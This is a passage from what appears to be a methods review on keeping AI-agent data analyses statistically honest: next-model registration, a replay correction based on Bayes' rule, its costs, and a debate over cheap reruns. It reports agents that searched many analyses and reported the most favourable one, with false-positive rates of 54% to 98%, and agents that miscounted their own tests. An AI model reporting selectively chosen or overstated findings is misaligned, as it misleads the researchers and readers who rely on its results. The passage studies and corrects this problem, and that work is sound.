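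The mitigation rates partly reflect the low threshold for counting a result as a hack. With 100 pairs of diaries, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. A one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%. Only two of the 184 results reached that, and neither configuration did so on the next model. In the diary task, 27% of hacks carried over, while 24% of all usable results were hacks. A configuration that had worked once was hardly more likely than any other to work again, so most of these hacks were probably due to chance. In the review task, 26% carried over against a base rate of 12%, which suggests that some prompts had a lasting bias.

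Much of the protection therefore comes from allowing only one attempt. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher who waited for a new model and then searched the configurations would often have succeeded.

A researcher who tried to choose the most transferable hack would also have failed at least 60% of the time, and one who registered for a single company's models would have failed at least 50% of the time, though some of those groups were small. The protocol didn't make real effects harder to find. When the team resampled the diaries to create true differences, measurements with the next model detected them about as often as second measurements with the same model.

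### When waiting doesn't work

Someone who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of 10.3 days, and a mean of 14.5 days, for the next eligible model. That is short compared with the time it takes to write a paper, but long for an agent that finishes an analysis in 15 minutes. These figures also assume that the team accepts general-purpose models from four large companies. A team that needs a small open-weight model, or one trained for medical records, might wait months.

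Switching to a new model can also change the question. In the diary task, the model is a measuring instrument, so any competent model will do. But if researchers want to know whether a particular chatbot flatters its users, that chatbot is the subject of the study, and its successor is a different subject. A null result on the successor might mean that the original finding was false, or that it was true and the company fixed the problem, so a hospital deciding whether to keep using a model needs a test of that model.

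Both situations arise in the sycophancy experiment. The claim concerns training runs of one base model, so repeating the test on a newer base model would test the broader claim that the method generalises. The scoring model, however, is only an instrument. The team could register that the next eligible model will score the replies, so that the agent couldn't tune its method to that model's quirks during development. People would still have to check the new model's accuracy separately for each training method.

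### Replaying the agent

Sometimes there is no unseen data or model, for example when a team has one finished survey and the agent has already looked at all of it. Gunsilius and colleagues designed their replay correction for this case.

The agents were asked for a compelling finding from simulated trials of an employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants and 18 outcomes, from earnings to psychological distress, and the agent could choose the outcome, the participants and the regression. The false-positive rate was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 98% for GPT-6-Luna.

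The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let p be the p-value of a particular analysis and u the value the agent reported. If there is no effect and someone fixed the analysis in advance, the chance that p is at most u is simply u. But the agent chose the analysis after looking at the data, so the relevant probability is the chance of such a small p-value among datasets on which the agent would choose this analysis:

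P(p ≤ u | chosen) = P(p ≤ u) × P(chosen | p ≤ u) / P(chosen) = u × λ

The multiplier λ is the agent's chance of choosing the analysis when its result is at least as favourable as the one observed, divided by the agent's overall chance of choosing that analysis. If the agent ignores the results when choosing, λ is 1 and the p-value is unchanged.

In an earlier example, the agent has two independent measures of sycophancy and tests only the one with the larger gap. It chooses each measure half the time overall. When the first measure has a p-value of 0.05 or less, the agent chooses it unless the second measure's p-value is even smaller, so it chooses the first measure 97.5% of the time. Choosing this way multiplies the false-positive rate by 0.975/0.5 = 1.95, which raises it from 5% to the 9.75% calculated before.

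For a real agent nobody knows these probabilities, but the team can estimate them by running the agent again:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data.
2. Run the agent's original analysis code on each one, and sort the subsamples by whether the p-value is at most u or larger.
3. Give a fresh copy of the agent the original prompt and one subsample, and repeat this many times in each group.
4. Count how often the agent chooses the same analysis. Call the share a₁ in the favourable group and a₀ in the other.
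5. Calculate λ = a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀) and multiply u by it.

In the application to immigration and welfare, the prompt came from a fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted a compelling finding for a policy brief. GPT-6-Luna tried the same regression on six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest estimate (p = 0.0123). On subsamples of 16 of the 46 countries, it chose that analysis in 79 of 500 favourable replays (a₁ = 15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (a₀ = 6.4%). The multiplier λ is 2.42, so the corrected p-value is 0.0299, which is still significant. With the same multiplier, a reported p-value of 0.03 would have been corrected to about 0.07 and would no longer have been significant.

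### What the replay correction assumes and costs

The correction is valid only under several conditions:

- The prompt doesn't depend on the data. If a person reads the first results and asks the agent to try something else, replaying the agent no longer reproduces the selection.
- The data consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries. The method doesn't cover time series.
- The p-value would be correct if someone had fixed the analysis in advance.
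- The agent accurately reports which analysis it ran, and recognises when a replay has chosen the same one.
- The agent's preference for favourable results is about as strong on the small subsamples as on the full data.
- The agent has a reasonable chance of choosing the same analysis again.

The last condition fails easily when the prompt is open-ended. In the simulated trials, agents rarely repeated their original choice, and 19 of 99 analyses never came up again in 640 replays. When that happens, the method gives no estimate and treats the result as not significant. The condition about subsamples is harder to check. An effect large enough to influence the agent's choice in the full data may not show up in a tenth of it, and more replays can't fix that.

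Replays also take far more computing than the analysis itself. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. Miao and colleagues reported 15 minutes and $1.68 per analysis, so 1,000 replays would take 250 hours of agent time and cost $1,680, although they can run in parallel. That is affordable for a survey, but in the sycophancy experiment each replay would repeat all of development and take up to 240 GPU-hours, so 240 replays would take up to 57,600.

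In the simulations, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1% with 640 replays per dataset. The median multiplier was 19, so a typical result needed an uncorrected p-value below about 0.0026 to remain significant.

Gunsilius and colleagues also simulated trials in which the programme did raise employment, and compared the correction with two other tests.

| True rise in employment | Test fixed in advance | Agent's analysis on a new dataset | Replay correction, 240 replays |
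|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 points | 78.8% | 67.9% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 points | 99.0% | 98.0% | 87.9% |

Running the agent's chosen analysis on a new dataset of the same size worked clearly better than correcting the p-value, but it would take another 2,000 participants. Splitting the original 2,000 is a fairer comparison. If the agent picked the right outcome from one half, a test on the other half would detect the two effects about 50% and 86% of the time. The replay correction did about as well as this simple split but took much more computing. With 240 replays it was too strict, with a false-positive rate of only 2%, so more replays would probably improve it somewhat. Its main advantage over a split is that a team can apply it after the agent has seen all the data.

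### Why agents can't correct for their own search

The agents often adjusted their own p-values for multiple testing, but inconsistently. In an application to a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 regressions and applied a standard correction that raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, it counted anywhere from 6 to 194 regressions. Replaying the agent gave a corrected p-value of 0.053. The agent's count was too low because it left out analyses the agent would have tried on other data, but the standard correction was still far too harsh because it assumed the agent would always report whichever test looked best.

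How much an agent selects also depends on the model and the task. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data, and its multiplier was almost exactly 1. But it reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials.

Results about one generation of agents may not hold for the next. In the immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposite beliefs reached opposite conclusions. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same result with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief. A correction that measures what a particular agent does on a particular task therefore has a clear advantage. An alternative, the agentic bootstrap of Miao and colleagues, compares a result with those of many other plausible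 analyses of the same data.

### The dispute over cheap reruns

Replays are practical only because agents cost little to rerun, and Horton and colleagues saw this low cost as a reason not to preregister. Their argument has some merit, because a sceptical reader can change the prompt, rerun the experiment and see within minutes whether the finding holds.

Vaccaro replies that something has to replace cost as a limit on the search, and points to a precedent in meta-analyses, which combine the results of published studies. Reanalysing published studies costs almost nothing, yet researchers widely endorse registering meta-analyses in PROSPERO, a public registry, because there are so many ways to choose the studies and outcomes. Vaccaro also argues that often nobody does the rerunning, because reviewers have deadlines and other researchers have to pay for the runs, whereas preregistration places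 the burden on the people who know what they tried.

Thomas and colleagues point out that a result can look reproducible even if it came from a search for a favourable prompt. Rerunning the published prompt on the same model and data therefore proves little. To test the result, the reader has to change the prompt, the data or the model, and decide how many of the variants must show the same result.

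A researcher can run an experiment that takes little compute before registering it, and someone doing a meta-analysis may have read the studies first. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to attest that data collection hasn't begun, which makes lying riskier but can't prevent it. When an experiment takes little compute, a registration is much more convincing if it commits the researcher to data or a model that doesn't exist yet. By contrast, the final runs of the sycophancy experiment take 96 GPU-hours, so few readers will repeat them, and the usual argument for registering compute-intensive experiments still applies.

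### What each design leaves to people

| Design | What people fix in advance | What the agent can choose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One held-out set | How to split the data, when the agent must commit, the verdict rule | The hypothesis and the analysis | A smaller final test |
| Reusable holdout | The threshold, the noise and the budget | Every query until the budget runs out | A very large held-out set |
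| Next model | The full procedure and the eligible models | The procedure, while the agent develops it on current models | A wait, and a result about a different model |
| Replay correction | The prompt and the unit for drawing subsamples | The hypothesis and the analysis, after seeing all the data | Hundreds of extra agent runs |

When a design reserves a single held-out set or a future model for the final test, a person can pause the agent before that test and read the one analysis it has committed to. This takes far less time than approving every branch of a plan in advance. The person can also reject the analysis and send the agent back to explore further without affecting the error rate, because nobody has used the held-out data or the future model yet.

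Someone has to review the claim during that pause, because unseen data can confirm a badly chosen claim. For example, if the agent settles on a metric that leaves out refusals, any false improvement this creates will appear in the new conversations as reliably as in the old ones.

The replay correction has no such pause. People write the prompt and then receive a claim and its result together. If they dislike the agent's choice of outcome and ask for another, they make a selection that the replays don't include. They can accept or discard the claim, but they need new data if they want to change it.
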